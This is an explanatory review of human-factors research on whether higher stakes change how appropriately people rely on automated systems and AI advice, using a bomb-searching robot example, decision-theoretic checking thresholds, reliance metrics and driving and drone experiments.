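# Risk and appropriate reliance on automation: whether higher stakes change how well people use automated systems, and how perceived risk compares with actual risk

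## What do reliance, reliability and risk mean here?

Automation is a machine or program that does part of a task a person could do, such as an autopilot, a search robot or a program that advises doctors. People rely on it when their behaviour depends on it. Researchers in human factors psychology, the study of how people work with equipment, want to know why people sometimes have accidents because they followed a machine and at other times overrule a machine that was right. Part of the question is how danger affects this choice. A person who stands to lose a lot might use the machine more, use it less, or get better at telling when to use it. Researchers can easily confuse these outcomes, because "reliance", "trust" and "risk" each have more than one meaning.

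Suppose a robot searches a building for explosives, room by room, while a soldier stays outside and watches the perimeter. Talone (2019), in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, gave volunteers a similar job in virtual reality. In a simplified version, the robot reports "clear" or "object found" after each room, and the soldier can either accept the report or check the robot's camera feed, which takes her eyes off the perimeter.

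The robot's reliability is the share of rooms it gets right. A robot that is right in 90 rooms out of 100 has a reliability of 90%, even if it almost never errs in bright, tidy rooms and errs constantly in dark, cluttered ones. Reliability information is whatever the soldier hears about this beforehand. She might hear that the robot is right nine times in ten, or that it is poor in the dark. The second is probably more useful, since it gives her a reason to treat some rooms differently from others.

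### Relying, checking and getting it right

The soldier relies on the robot when she accepts its report, when she leaves it in charge of the search instead of steering it herself, and when she doesn't check what it tells her. Checking before acting is called verification. It always takes some time or attention, and here it leaves the perimeter unwatched for a few seconds. Lee and See (2004) treat reliance as switching automation on or off in their much-cited review, *Trust in Automation*, but they say that this is a simplification and that real reliance comes in degrees. For example, a soldier who opens the feed in three rooms out of ten relies on the robot partly. An experimenter who counts only how often soldiers agree with the robot can't distinguish a soldier who looked carefully and reached the same answer from one who accepted the report without looking.

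Relying on automation can be a good or a bad decision. Lee and See take two terms for the errors from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when one shouldn't, and disuse is rejecting automation that could do the job. Lee and See's examples of misuse include an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse, perhaps a more common kind of case, is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Overreliance and underreliance are the same two errors in a single decision. Overreliance is accepting a wrong report, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. If the soldier rejects a wrong report, she makes a correct rejection.

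Appropriate reliance means relying on the machine when it is right or does better than the person, and not otherwise. These two criteria can disagree. Say the robot is right in 90% of rooms and the soldier, working from the camera feed, would be right in 70%. In the seventh room the robot reports "clear" but misses a device, and the soldier accepts the report. She overrelied if an experimenter scores room by room. Over the whole building, though, accepting every report was better than substituting her own judgement, and she could not have done better unless something about the seventh room gave the error away. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, a short paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lean to the second way of scoring. They compare the gains and losses a person can actually expect with and without the machine's help, and call a decision appropriate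 when it matches the better option. Room-by-room scoring is stricter, and it measures whether people can spot the particular cases in which the machine fails, which matters most when errors are dangerous.

### Alarms, and a narrower use of "reliance"

Researchers who study alarms use "reliance" more narrowly. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is not taking precautions while there is no alert. If the robot buzzes when it detects explosives, the soldier complies by clearing the area when it buzzes and relies on it by staying at her post while it is silent.

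The two responses deserve separate treatment because a single reliability figure can justify very different amounts of faith in each. Take 100 rooms, 10 of which hold explosives. The robot buzzes in 9 of those 10, and also buzzes by mistake in 9 of the 90 empty rooms. It is right 90 times out of 100. But it has buzzed 18 times and only 9 of the buzzes were true, so the chance that a buzz means explosives (its positive predictive value) is

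0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

The robot stayed silent in 82 rooms, and 81 of those were empty, so the chance that silence means safety (its negative predictive value) is about 99%. The soldier should trust this robot's silence much more than its buzz. She may still be right to act on every buzz, since ignoring a true one could kill people, but that depends on the consequences of each choice, which have to be weighed separately.

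People respond to differences of this kind, but imperfectly. In the experiment that first suggested the distinction, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. These warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display merged them with the information participants were judging.

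Outside alarm research, "reliance" usually covers both acting when a system gives a warning and holding back when it doesn't. So when a study reports that danger made people rely less, it matters which sense the researchers meant. A soldier who responds to every alarm and also checks every silent room is complying more and, in Meyer's sense, relying less.

### What people say and what they do

Trust is a separate concept, which Lee and See define as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter. If the soldier could see through the walls, she would have no uncertainty and no need to trust the robot. If a missed device couldn't hurt anyone or have any bad consequences for her, she wouldn't be vulnerable.

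It also matters that Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. They borrow from social psychology a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is a behaviour, so an operator may trust the automation without relying on it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so is more trouble than it is worth. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) also note in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, a paper on judging when autonomous spacecraft are ready for use, that an overloaded operator is likely to rely on an automated assistant even without trusting it.

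Some of the confusion arises because the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. Wisniewski and colleagues try to reconcile the two definitions with the example of a car navigation system. A driver may say that she trusts it to find the best route in rush hour but still take her usual road. On their account, the risk she perceives outweighs her favourable attitude. A questionnaire would record her attitude, while a log of her driving would record something closer to her intention.

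Researchers disagree about whether trust requires vulnerability. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, count a worker's confidence that a machine can finish a task as trust, even if failure would pose no risk to the worker. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022), who reviewed the foundational theories, hold that trust is needed only where risk exists or a person believes it does. In many laboratory tasks, participants lose nothing when the machine errs. Their ratings still measure trust under the broader definition, but under the narrower one they measure a belief about the machine's competence, which might not carry over to a building with real explosives in it.

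Lee and See also distinguish the calibration of trust from its resolution. Calibration is how closely trust matches the machine's actual capability. Resolution is how finely trust differentiates between levels of capability. A soldier who trusts every robot moderately may be well calibrated for an average robot, but her resolution is poor because her trust barely changes when a robot's capability changes a lot.

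### Risk as engineers assess it

Objective risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard that American military programmes use to assess hazards, turns this into a lookup table. An assessor first picks a severity category. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million, and "negligible" covers an injury that costs no working day or a loss under $100,000. Then the assessor picks a probability level, from "frequent" (likely to occur often in the life of an item) down to "improbable" (generally under one in a million). The matrix gives the result:

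| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", applies when the hazard no longer exists. If a missed device could kill someone and the chance of a miss is "remote", the search carries a serious risk. If the same robot is looking for mislaid tools worth a few hundred dollars, with the same chance of a miss, the risk is low.

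NASA's *Guidelines for Risk Management* (2017) similarly uses scores for likelihood and consequence to set a risk's priority. A worked example in NASA's *Guideline for Performing Risk Assessments* (2024) shows how much the consequence score depends on whose goals are considered. If a transistor fails and disables an infrared detector, the loss could be moderate for the mission as a whole, which NASA writes as 3x3 (likelihood 3, consequence 3). For the team that built the infrared instrument, the same failure is a total loss, so the risk becomes 3x5. The soldier outside the building and the commander who sent her may likewise face different risks from the same missed device.

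Risk matrices are crude. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* calls them a broad-brush technique and warns against using them alone for complex or high-consequence problems. A fire, for instance, can cause anything from no harm to many deaths, so it isn't obvious which cell it belongs in. The American matrix also gives the same label, "medium", to a one-in-a-million chance of death and to an injury that will probably happen at some point and causes the loss of a working day.

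For experiments on reliance the awkward part is that the machine's reliability is itself a piece of the risk. Go back to the 100 rooms. The chance that a device goes undetected in any one room is

chance of a device × chance the robot misses it × chance the soldier fails to catch the miss.

If she never checks, that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1, or one room in a hundred. If she checks and catches half of the robot's misses, it is one in two hundred. An experimenter who makes the task riskier by making the robot worse therefore changes both risk and reliability, and can't tell which one participants responded to. The cleaner method is to keep the robot's reliability the same and raise the stakes, meaning the size of the loss if the task goes wrong.

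### Risk as people feel it

Perceived risk is the soldier's own judgement or feeling of how risky the situation is, and it can differ from the objective figure. He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, make this distinction for cars, separating the risk a user experiences from the combination of accident probability and severity. To measure perceived risk, they put 25 drivers in a simulator with the automation in control and asked them after each event how dangerous it had been. The drivers also squeezed a pressure sensor on the steering wheel, harder the less safe they felt, which provided a continuous measure.

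The gap between perceived and actual risk is a persistent problem in laboratory studies. Telling a volunteer that a missed device will kill imaginary civilians raises the scenario's risk by a category or two on the matrix, but she may feel little risk herself. Careful experimenters therefore include a manipulation check, which measures whether participants experienced the "high risk" condition as riskier. Without one, a finding that risk made no difference could mean either that people ignore risk or that the participants felt none.

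Perceived risk can also come from the task or from depending on the machine, which researchers call situational risk and relational risk. When a robot searches a building for explosives, the situational risk is that the building may be full of them, and the relational risk is that the robot may miss them. *No Risk No Trust* (Li, Holthausen and colleagues, 2019) measured the two separately in automated driving. Across nine driving scenarios, participants distinguished levels of risk by the type of traffic and by whether other vehicles behaved abnormally. A second experiment varied the situation and what the researchers told participants about the system's reliability. Relational risk was lowest in a low-risk situation when participants had heard that the system was highly reliable.

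That result suggests that the two feelings occur together to some extent, but they needn't. A dull warehouse searched by an unreliable robot is low on the first and high on the second, and a booby-trapped house searched by an excellent robot is the reverse. The two can even have opposite effects on whether the soldier relies on the robot. If snipers cover the entrance, going in to check the robot's work might kill her, so the danger is a reason to accept its reports. If the street is quiet and the only threat is a device the robot might miss, more danger is a reason to check. Both are "high-risk missions", so a researcher who varies risk without specifying where the danger comes from may see reliance rise or fall.

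### Less reliance versus better reliance

Moderation means that one factor changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. It appears in data as a statistical interaction. For example, an experimenter could run the building search with a good robot, which is right in 90% of rooms, and a poor one, which is right in 30%, and count how often soldiers accept a report without checking. In the invented figures below, the first column shows low stakes, and the other two show different possible results of raising the stakes.

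| | Low stakes | High stakes, if soldiers grow warier of both robots | High stakes, if soldiers tell the robots apart better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the good robot's reports | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| Accept the poor robot's reports | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Average reliance | 55% | 35% | 55% |
| Gap between the robots | 30 points | 30 points | 60 points |
| Appropriate choices | 65% | 65% | 80% |

The last row counts accepting the good robot's reports and checking the poor one's as appropriate, and averages the two. When soldiers grow warier of both robots, risk lowers reliance by 20 points but doesn't interact with reliability. Soldiers accept fewer of the poor robot's reports but also fewer of the good one's, so the share of appropriate choices stays at 65%. When soldiers tell the robots apart better, average reliance doesn't change, but the gap in reliance between the two robots doubles.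 Here risk moderates the effect of reliability, and the soldiers' behaviour shows what Lee and See would call better resolution.

A researcher who recorded only average reliance would therefore report a large effect of risk in the case where people got no better at using the automation, and no effect in the case where they did.

Weighting the two errors equally is a simplification. When lives are at stake, trusting the unreliable robot is worse than double-checking the reliable one, so being warier of both may be sensible even though the score in the last row does not change.

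Interactions are also harder to detect. With equal numbers of people in each cell, and each person in only one cell, the standard error of a difference between two gaps is twice that of a difference between two column averages. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting a plain shift of the same size. Also, if soldiers already accept 98% of the good robot's reports at low stakes, that figure can barely rise, so the gap between the robots can widen only if soldiers become more suspicious of the poor one.

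## How should reliance change as the stakes rise?

Whether a careful person should rely on a machine less when more is at stake depends on what she can do instead. The soldier outside the building might replace the robot's report with her own guess, spend time checking the camera feed, or have to decide whether a buzz justifies an evacuation. Higher stakes affect these choices differently, and sometimes not at all.

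### Using the robot's answer or her own

Suppose the soldier can't check the robot's verdict on a room and has to report either that verdict or her own. A wrong report causes a loss of S in either case. If the robot is right with probability r and she is right with probability h, her expected loss is (1 − r)S with the robot's verdict and (1 − h)S with her own. The robot's verdict is better whenever r is larger than h, regardless of S, because S multiplies both losses. If the robot is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, its verdict is the better choice whether a mistake would mean losing ten dollars or a life.

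Higher stakes make it more important to pick the better performer, because the gap in expected loss, 0.2S here, grows with S, but they don't change which performer is better. Risk aversion doesn't change that either, because both options have the same two possible results, and anyone who would rather not lose S should take the smaller chance of losing it. So if people who can't check override a better machine more often when the stakes rise, the extra overrides are mistakes, even if they feel prudent.

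*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the same rule for machines whose errors follow no pattern. She should always use the machine if it is better on average, and never if it is worse. When the errors do follow a pattern, r and h should be the values for the kind of room in front of her. If the robot is right in 95% of bright rooms and 50% of dark ones, and she is right in 70% of both, she should use its verdict in bright rooms and her own in dark ones, whatever the stakes.

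### Paying to check

Checking changes this, because it has a price that need not grow with the stakes. Say a look at the camera feed costs c and catches a share d of the robot's errors. If she accepts a report unchecked, her expected loss is (1 − r)S. If she checks, it is c + (1 − d)(1 − r)S. Checking is better when the loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

d(1 − r)S > c, or S > c / (d(1 − r)).

With r = 0.9, d = 0.8 and c = 1, the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 0.1) = 12.5. At stakes of 10, a check saves 0.8 on average and costs 1, so she should accept the report. At stakes of 100, a check saves 8 on average, so she should check.

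The stakes at which checking the robot becomes worthwhile depend heavily on its reliability. Suppose it is right in 98% of bright rooms and 70% of dark ones. Checking is then worthwhile above stakes of about 4 in dark rooms, but only above 62.5 in bright ones. Below 4 the user should check nothing, and above 62.5 she should check everything, so knowing which rooms the robot handles well helps her only in between. Even a perfect decision maker would therefore use reliability information most at intermediate stakes, rather than more and more as risk rises.

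All of this assumes that checking never leads her to reject a correct report. If she wrongly overturns a share f of the robot's correct reports, the condition becomes (d(1 − r) − f·r)S > c. With f at 5%, the threshold in the original example rises from 12.5 to about 29. With f at 10%, the term in brackets is negative, so overturning reports based on her checks does more harm than good at any stakes.

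She could also reject a report without looking. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, gives a rule for this case, credited to Yang, that assumes checking always shows whether an alarm is true. If S is how much better a right response is than a wrong one, and c is the loss from checking, the operator should check an alarm when its chance of being true is between c/S and 1 − c/S. Above that range she should comply without looking, and below it she should ignore the alarm. If c is a quarter of S, the range is 25% to 75%. If S then doubles and c stays the same, the range widens to 12.5% to 87.5%. Higher stakes are therefore as much a reason not to reject alarms blindly as not to accept them blindly.

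Schuler also calculated the band for a real experiment, in which 125 students acted as drone operators, watching for threats while keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick. They lost 3.97 joystick points on average each time they looked at the threat images, and a correct decision about the threat earned at most 5. With those points the band is empty, so nobody should have checked. Yet the group whose alarms were right 46% of the time still checked 65% of alarms in the last quarter of the session. If a correct decision had earned 9 points, by the same rough calculation, checking would have been the best policy for that group. Whether 65% is too much or too little therefore depends on the points at stake.

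### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

Clearing a building for nothing is a nuisance, and staying next to a bomb is much worse. If p is the chance that there really is a device, the soldier should evacuate when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

In the earlier example, a buzz from the robot meant explosives half the time, and silence still left about a 1.2% chance of them. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless evacuation, she should leave whenever the chance of explosives is above 10%. That means leaving when the robot buzzes and staying when it doesn't, even though half the buzzes are false. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and she should clear the area even when the robot is silent. In Meyer's terms, worse misses are a reason to comply more and rely less. But if needless evacuations become more dangerous in the same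 proportion, say because snipers cover the exit, the threshold doesn't change.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, extends this to a soldier who also has evidence of her own, such as a grainy image of the room. Her sensitivity, written d′, is how well her evidence separates rooms with devices from empty ones. Her criterion, β, is how strong the evidence must be before she acts. Strength here means how many times likelier the image would be if the room held a device than if it were empty. The criterion with the lowest expected loss is

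β = (chance the room is empty / chance it holds a device) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* and its successors apply this to people who work with automated classifiers. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best response uses one criterion when the system gives an alert and another when it doesn't. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the soldier's errors are independent of the robot's. After a buzz her criterion is 1/9, so she should stay only if the image is more than nine times as likely to come from an empty room as from a room with a device. After silence it is 9, so she should leave only if the image is more than nine times as likely to come from a room with a device as from an empty one. If a miss becomes twice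 as bad, both criteria halve.

### Nerves, time and other work

Risk aversion matters once she can check. At stakes of 10 in the original example, an unchecked report carries a 10% chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 1. Checking brings a certain loss of 1 and leaves a 2% chance of losing 10, for a total expected loss of 1.2. Someone who cares only about averages should accept the report unchecked, but someone who dreads the large loss might reasonably take on the extra 0.2 in expected loss, much as people buy insurance.

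Limited time can remove the effect of stakes. If the soldier has time to check only 20 rooms out of 100, she should pick the 20 where a check prevents the most loss. Doubling the stakes in every room changes neither the ranking nor the number of checks, so an experimenter would find that risk had no effect on her reliance. In practice, time pressure can itself affect reliance. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes earlier work in which it sometimes raised and sometimes lowered reliance on AI, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

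The term c includes the harm from neglecting other tasks while she looks at the feed. If a mission is riskier because attackers may approach the perimeter, c rises too. If c rises in proportion to S, the stakes cancel again.

"Less reliance at high risk" is therefore neither right nor wrong in itself. The best response depends on what the danger changes:

| What the higher risk changes | Best response |
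|---|---|
| Every wrong answer costs more, and she can't check | Keep using the better performer |
| Wrong answers cost more, and a check costs the same | Check more, including reports she used to reject unseen |
| Wrong answers and checks both cost more, in proportion | No change |
| Misses cost more, and false alarms cost the same | Respond to more buzzes, trust silence less |
| False alarms cost more, and misses cost the same | Respond to fewer buzzes, trust silence more |
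| The machine makes more errors | Check more, or use her own answer if it is now better |

### Scoring people's choices

Researchers usually can't calculate the ideal policy for a real task, so they score each choice to accept or reject advice by whether the advice was right. This gives the share of right advice a person accepts and the share of wrong advice the person rejects. Both rates are needed, because someone who rejects all advice gets a perfect score on the second.

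Signal detection theory is useful here too, with right advice as the "signal" and acceptance as the response. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking this way. Sensitivity is then z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject whatever the quality of the advice. In these invented figures, a soldier receives 100 reports, of which 80 are right:

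| | Low stakes | High stakes, if she only grows more sceptical | High stakes, if she grows more discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reports accepted | 90% | 69% | 90% |
| Wrong reports rejected | 39% | 69% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 80 | 69 | 87 |

The sceptical soldier is no better at telling right reports from wrong ones, although a study that counted only correct rejections would show a large improvement in both high-stakes columns. She accepts about 6 fewer wrong reports but rejects about 17 more right ones. This is better overall only if accepting a wrong report does at least 2.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true of explosives but probably isn't true of mislaid tools.

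The effect of this shift also depends on how many of the reports are wrong. If the experimenter makes half of them wrong to collect more errors, the same shift towards scepticism raises her correct decisions from 64 to 69 out of 100. *Beyond AI advice* shows that, in general, a neutral bias is best when person and machine are about equally accurate, and a tendency to accept helps when the machine is better.

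Experiments on AI advice have found similar shifts. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance compared with one that recommended an answer, but it increased underreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate choices by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The explanations didn't measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

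### Relative reliance

These scores also count cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the advice. To exclude them, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer alone, see the advice and answer again, and they count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where her first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
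- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which she keeps her own answer, out of those where her first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without explanations, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%, and the researchers concluded that people were largely able to recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous. An RSR of 72% means people dropped a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they dropped a wrong answer for right advice (30%). People who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have scored almost the same. With explanations, people switched to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39% of the time. This suggests they could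 tell the two apart to some extent, though the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

People asked for a first answer may anchor on it, and many real decisions don't begin with one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) does not require a first answer. It compares how often people follow the advice with how accurate their final decisions are. If an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions, someone who follows it in 70% of cases can end up anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which cases she picks. She will average 58% if she can't tell good advice from bad. In another of the paper's examples, two interventions each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them, but one makes people follow the AI less and more selectively, while the other makes them follow it far more and choose less well when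 to do so.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the same two problems, relying the wrong amount and discriminating poorly, by the payoff lost to each. Suppose a soldier and a robot disagree about 100 rooms. The robot is right in 90% of the 60 bright rooms and 30% of the 40 dark ones, and the soldier is right in the rest. Always following the robot gives 66 correct answers, and following it only in bright rooms gives 82. A soldier who follows it in 60 rooms chosen at random gets about 53 right. She relies on it as often as she should, so her whole loss comes from poor discrimination. Another soldier follows it in only 30 rooms, all bright, and gets 58 right, so her whole loss comes from relying too little. Because the framework scores payoffs, a researcher can also weight misses and false alarms differently, which a count of correct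 choices doesn't do.

### Bad luck and bad judgement

Most of these scores judge each room separately and count relying on the advice as appropriate if the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is the wrong standard. By this standard, the soldier who accepted the robot's mistaken report in the seventh room overrelied, even if nothing about the room showed that the report was wrong. Identical decisions can also get opposite scores. If two loan applications look exactly alike and one borrower later defaults, relying on the same prediction was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other. Like Wisniewski and colleagues, Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person or the system could be expected to do better, which they call strategy-graded reliance.

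That expectation should rise with what the person knows. She may know only the machine's past record. She may also recognise a kind of case the machine handles badly, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or she may know that the machine almost never raises a false alarm, so she can accept its alarms and check only the cases where it raises none.

Stakes also matter here because they affect whether the information from a check is worth the effort. In the original example, a soldier who accepts a report without checking it chooses well at stakes of 10, even if the room holds a device, but badly at stakes of 100, even if the room is empty. Grading these two choices by their outcomes would reverse both verdicts.

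The difference matters most when the machine's errors follow no pattern and the participant cannot check its output. If the machine performs better than she does, she should accept all of its output, so her rate of correct rejection will be zero at any level of risk. An experimenter who scores only outcomes might conclude that higher risk failed to improve her judgement, although she had no way to identify the errors.

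Outcome grading persists because it needs only a record of which advice was right. Grading by information is harder because it requires deciding what each participant knew, and people often misjudge the probabilities involved. The benchmark from Guo and colleagues is a workable compromise. It compares participants with an ideal decision maker who sees the same case, advice and first answer, so it doesn't penalise them for errors nobody could have spotted from that information.

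## Do people use automation less when risk is higher?

Few experiments on risk compare people with an ideal decision maker. Most measure behaviour, such as how often drivers take the wheel or operators step in for a machine, and check whether it changes when the situation becomes more dangerous. In most of these, people used the machine less at high risk, but there are exceptions, and the literature is small. In their review *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, Stuck and Tomlinson called the research limited and concluded that risk affects how people behave towards automation, a conclusion that doesn't specify whether people use it more or less.

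In an early experiment, Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people planning routes with an automated aid relied on it less when the roads had driving hazards. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, cite two similar results. In a decision-making task, people relied less on automated suggestions when wrong decisions had worse consequences. In a desk-based driving game, players took over from the car more often when they came across burning vehicles and corpses on the road.

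It isn't clear that these people were right to use the route planner less. If it already steered around the hazards, a careful driver had no reason to stop using it. If it ignored them, the hazards made its routes worse as well as making the trip more dangerous, and people may have been responding to the bad routes rather than to the danger itself. Much of the later work has the same ambiguity.

### Raising only the stakes

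One way around the problem is to keep the machine the same and change only what people can lose. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report to the US Air Force's basic research office, describes such an experiment from George Mason University. Thirty participants each started with $50 and played a seven-minute air defence simulation. Anyone who fell below a set score stood to lose $10 in the low-risk group and $40 in the high-risk group. Shaw chose $40 because earlier research suggested that people become averse to losses at about that amount.

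Each participant used four drones to guard one zone against enemies heading for a no-fly area. An automated teammate guarded the neighbouring zone with four more drones. Participants could send their drones into the teammate's zone to destroy enemies there, and Shaw treated frequent interventions as a sign of low trust.

The high-risk group intervened more and let fewer enemies into the no-fly area, but didn't score significantly higher. Shaw concluded that operators in high-risk situations may rely too little on automation and give themselves unnecessary work.

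The scoring rules help to judge that conclusion. They covered two types of enemy, red and orange:

| What happens to an enemy in the teammate's zone | Red | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| The teammate destroys it | +50 | +25 |
| The participant destroys it | +30 | +15 |
| It reaches the no-fly area | −30 | −15 |

Let q be the chance that the teammate destroys a red enemy if the participant leaves it alone. The expected score from leaving it alone is

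50q − 30(1 − q) = 80q − 30.

An intervention that always succeeds earns 30. Leaving the teammate alone earns the same on average when 80q − 30 = 30, so the break-even reliability is q = 0.75. It is also 0.75 for the orange enemies (40q − 15 = 15). A participant should therefore leave the teammate alone if it stops more than three in four enemies and step in if it stops fewer.

This also explains how incursions could fall without the score rising. A participant who steps in gains 60 points if the teammate would have missed the red enemy and loses 20 if it would have hit it, so three needless interventions cancel out one useful one. If the teammate stops 30 of 40 red enemies, a participant who never intervenes collects 30 × 50 − 10 × 30 = 1,200 points. One who destroys all 40 personally also collects 1,200, with ten fewer incursions. Shaw's results are therefore roughly what we would expect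 from a teammate with a reliability near 0.75. They would look the same if scores did differ slightly but 30 participants were too few to detect it.

The break-even reliability is lower if interventions sometimes fail or distract participants from their own zone. If an intervention succeeds with probability s, and has a probability k of letting through an enemy of the same colour that the participant would otherwise have destroyed in their own zone, the break-even reliability is 0.75s − k. For example, it is 0.5 when s = 0.8 and k = 0.1. Shaw doesn't report the teammate's actual success rate, so we can't tell whether the high-risk group relied too little or the low-risk group relied too much.

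By this calculation, the strategy most likely to avoid a loss was the same at $10 and at $40, because both groups had to clear the same score. But a larger loss can make people try harder. Guarding two zones is more tiring than guarding one, and some participants may have thought it worth the effort for $40 but not for $10. In that case, the extra interventions would reflect more effort, not necessarily less trust. If the high-risk group also defended its own zone better, that would be a sign of this.

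Satterfield's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, which Shaw supervised, also begins with a study of whether trust in an autonomous teammate differs between low and high risk. This is very likely the same experiment as Shaw's first study, so the two should count once. Shaw lists a 2017 conference paper on risk by Satterfield and colleagues among the products of the same grant. The dissertation's other study asked whether experience with the automation changes the effect of risk. Across both studies, Satterfield found that trust fell after people had seen the automation fail in training, but the evidence that higher risk lowered trust was mixed.

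### Danger mixed with signs of a worse machine

The largest drop in reliance comes from a driving simulator study. Ebinger and colleagues tested 40 drivers in a car with conditional automation, which lets drivers look away from the road but requires them to take over when prompted. During each drive of about 15 minutes, the drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet, and the experimenters asked them eight times to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

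The low-risk drive took place in sunshine. In the high-risk drive it rained heavily, visibility was poor, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half of their pay depended on how well they drove, but paid everyone the full amount.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
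| Share of time looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |

These differences are large. Over a 15-minute drive, the drop in time spent looking at the tablet amounts to more than two extra minutes of attention to the road. The takeover comparison uses data from only 34 of the 40 drivers and the eye-tracking comparison from 33, but both results are clearly statistically significant.

The high-risk condition mixed higher stakes with evidence that the automation was unreliable. Rain and money raise the risk without showing how well the car drives, whereas a swerve suggests that the car isn't steering properly. Ebinger and colleagues included swerves to raise the probability of an accident, but a driver who grabs the wheel after a swerve may have concluded that the automation is bad. Drivers took over two more times on average in the high-risk drive, which had four swerves. That is about what we would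 expect if they had reacted to every other swerve and ignored the rain and the money.

The researchers also told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation, to help them keep the conditions distinct. This gave drivers another reason to attribute the swerving to a worse car rather than worse weather.

Every driver also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this couldn't have produced their result, since people tend to trust automation more as they use it, which would have raised trust in the second drive. But the order could still have affected the result if drivers were more tired of the videos by the second drive, or more practised at taking over.

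In the third drive, the researchers didn't manipulate risk, but the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by roughly a third after the first failure, whether it came early in the drive (31%) or late (35%). Drivers who had the early failures also paid more attention to the road, and both their trust and their attention moved back towards earlier levels once the car drove properly again. Drivers therefore reacted strongly to bad steering even without rain, but these swerves were much more violent than those in the high-risk drive, so the two drives are only loosely comparable.

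Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) separated the two kinds of risk in *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their 36 drivers each completed four simulated drives, in varying order. The car's collision warnings were always right in two drives and false in 3 of 10 encounters in the other two. In half of the drives, fog cut visibility from about 1,000 feet to 500. In preliminary results from 27 drivers, unreliable warnings lowered trust, while fog had little effect. The researchers had expected drivers to rely on the car more in fog because they would need more help when they couldn't see far. These results are trust ratings, not takeover counts, so they can't establish what caused the takeovers in Ebinger's experiment, but they suggest that the swerves were a more likely cause than the rain.

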